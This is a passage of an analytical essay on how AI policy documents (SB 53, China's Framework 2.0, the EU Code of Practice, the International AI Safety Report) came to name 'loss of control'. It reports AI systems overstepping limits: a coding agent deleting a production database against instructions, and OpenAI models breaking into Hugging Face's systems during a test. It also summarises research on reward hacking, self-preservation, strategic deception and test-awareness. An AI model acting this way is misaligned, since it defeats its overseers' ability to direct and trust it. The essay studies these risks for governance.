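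SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give loss of control as an example. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had also placed loss of control among malfunctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, connect the term in SB 53 with an earlier expert report on frontier AI for California's governor. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of that expert report, later helped write the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

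### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If a broad word can make goal-directed failures easy to overlook, this is likely to happen in a document organised around *anquan*.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards adopted version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "safety" in the framework's title and as "security" in the committee's name. China Daily's English report on the framework uses the phrase "AI security risks".

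Version 2.0 nevertheless adds a principle, which China Daily describes as focusing on trustworthy applications and "the prevention of the loss of control". Version 1.0, from 2024, listed AI becoming uncontrollable as a future danger but did not make preventing it a principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

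The word *anquan* stayed the same while the policy changed, so it cannot explain the change. The committee specialises in cybersecurity, and its members were probably more likely than most people to take *anquan* to mean protection from attackers, but they still added the principle.

This comparison is weakened by a difference between the readers. Chinese readers know that *anquan* has two senses and can tell from context which one a writer means, whereas an engineer who reads "robust" may not know that it has another sense. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that a broad word need not hide a risk, but weaker evidence about words whose ambiguity readers don't notice.

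*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as a standards roadmap, so it guides later rules more than it binds anyone now. Foreign ideas may have influenced it. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and an expert told China Daily that version 2.0 moved closer to international norms. The framework also came out in both Chinese and English (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). But an expert's remark is much weaker evidence of influence than the fifteen copied words in the AI Act.

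| Document | Key phrase | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No |
| AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | The same phrase | Not by itself, but it helps to interpret binding duties |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Only companies that sign it, as one way to comply with the Act |
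| California's SB 53, 2025 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes, developers of the largest models |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | "the prevention of the loss of control", in China Daily's English | No, it guides later standards |

### "Loss of control" is ambiguous too

The newer term "loss of control" has at least as many meanings as "robustness", "safety" and "explainability". In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that radioactive material has gone missing. Stix and colleagues found no agreed meaning in AI either.

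The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Charlotte Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the term covers cases where people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues, Stix among them, settled the question by including cases where regaining control is extremely costly. The section deals only with active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, and not the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control.

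The Code's definition is much easier to meet. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably loss of control under the Code, because nobody could reliably direct the system, but it is not under the international report, because people easily regained control. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably also meet the Code's definition but not the report's.

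A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 goes further. Its definition of loss of control covers a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators. The loan agent meets this definition even if the bank could switch it off immediately.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the dangers of AI. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation, such as the loan agent, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain at a high cost, and strict loss of control means human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion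 in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national disasters.

Legislators adopted "loss of control" despite this confusion, so a term evidently doesn't need one settled meaning to enter law. But ambiguity can still affect what the law achieves. For example, a company that applied the international report's definition could dismiss most of the incidents that the Code's definition covers.

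### What had changed by the time of the summit

One change was the term itself. Stix and colleagues found that most of the works they reviewed never use "loss of control", and they suspect that it is a recent label for this kind of threat. Officials can picture loss of control without a theory of a model's goals, which gives the term a practical advantage over "misalignment". A good name may have helped, but it was neither strictly necessary nor enough. The governments at Bletchley described the problem without using the label. The European expert group had also described it in its 2018 draft, in terms of lost alignment, but then cut the explanation.

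In some cases, the people writing the documents had also changed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Schaake is one of its senior advisers. So people who had spent months on the evidence about loss of control were writing the European rules on it, whereas none of the six experts named in the transatlantic glossary came from an alignment laboratory. This probably explains much of the Code's detail, but less about the Declaration, which governments agreed among themselves.

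More capable models seem to be the main reason these documents name loss of control. ChatGPT came out a year before the Bletchley summit, where governments justified their concern by pointing to abilities that "are not fully understood". The European and Californian rules apply only to the most advanced models, which they identify partly by the computing power used in training.

Scope probably also explains why NIST could remove mention of badly specified goals from its generative AI profile less than nine months after the United States agreed to the Declaration. The profile covered generative AI in general, including ordinary uses.

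The same thing has happened to bias. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, citing the Bletchley Declaration's use of "frontier", and left the broader concerns to other bodies. Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the report neglects bias fits this edition much better than the one they criticised. The omission was a documented decision about scope, made by people who understood what "bias" meant.

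Most of the experiments in which language models deceived their trainers or monitors came after the summit, so new evidence cannot explain the Declaration, though it may have influenced the texts of 2025. The term, some of the authors, the models and the evidence all changed within about three years, so the documents alone cannot show exactly how much each change contributed.

### Was the earlier silence a mistake?

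Somebody who left loss of control out of a standard in 2019 could argue that nobody had shown it was possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examines how far the evidence has improved, reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control.

Three of the researchers rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on three points: whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study's finding counted as speculative if any of its ratings was "insufficient". With two ratings of "reasonable" and one of "caution", the property counted as highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against it. With one "reasonable" and two "cautions",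 the property counted as only weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

Six properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Autonomous replication, in which a model makes and maintains copies of itself, was rated speculative because the only two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

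"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine the eight verdicts into a probability, since nobody knows how the properties interact. The properties are not independent. A model that can copy itself to a new server, for example, probably also knows a good deal about its own situation. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being present, the chance of all eight being present would be only 17% (0.8⁸).

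The review gives some support to the view that the earlier silence was reasonable, because even after years of work no study had given strong evidence that any of these properties was present. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so they had no obvious motive to play down the evidence. They also expected their selection of studies to favour striking positive results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

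But two of the verdicts look out of date. The search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models available by mid-2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified test prompts as tests, which is one form of situational awareness. OpenAI o3's written reasoning had even included speculation that it might be facing a test of its alignment. The negative verdict depends largely on how hard it is to tell self-knowledge from memorised facts, and Uuk and colleagues found that more generous scoring could make it weakly positive.

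The conclusion about reward hacking relied on two studies, and the reviewers noted that nobody had confirmed that it emerged under natural conditions. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 provide much of that missing evidence. Although its models were taking a test, they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The disclosures provide much less evidence on whether a model could keep itself running against determined opposition.

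Some of the missing evidence may never be available, because no responsible researcher would release a model on the internet to see whether it could spread. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to expect less proof for risks of this kind than for simpler ones. Without a limit, that argument could justify rules against almost anything frightening. Uuk and colleagues recognise that society cannot guard against every imaginable danger, and they mostly recommend better tests, independent assessment and incident reporting.

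Other critics accept that loss of control is possible but rank it below current dangers. In reactions to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert considered biased outputs and election deepfakes more urgent than distant risks from artificial general intelligence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also puts current dangers first, namely misuse, false information and failures in critical systems. The report, written for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese technology companies and European research groups, treats loss of control as a potentially catastrophic risk whose triggers people don't yet understand well enough. Qiao and colleagues still want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to keep a way of shutting systems down.

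Leaving loss of control out of a general standard in 2019 was therefore defensible. Leaving out reward hacking is harder to defend, because researchers had already demonstrated it in simple systems and it can do harm without loss of control. The newer documents mostly address loss of control. The loan agent is too ordinary to fall under the rules on frontier models, and the older rules that do apply to it still don't mention its kind of failure.

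### Two initiatives at the end of 2026

AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

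"Internal controls" is also ambiguous, because auditors use it to mean a company's checks on its own staff and procedures, while an AI researcher might take it to mean limits on what a model can do. A standard that uses the auditors' meaning could require clear responsibilities and good records without requiring anyone to test a model for reward hacking.

*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it is still only a proposal.
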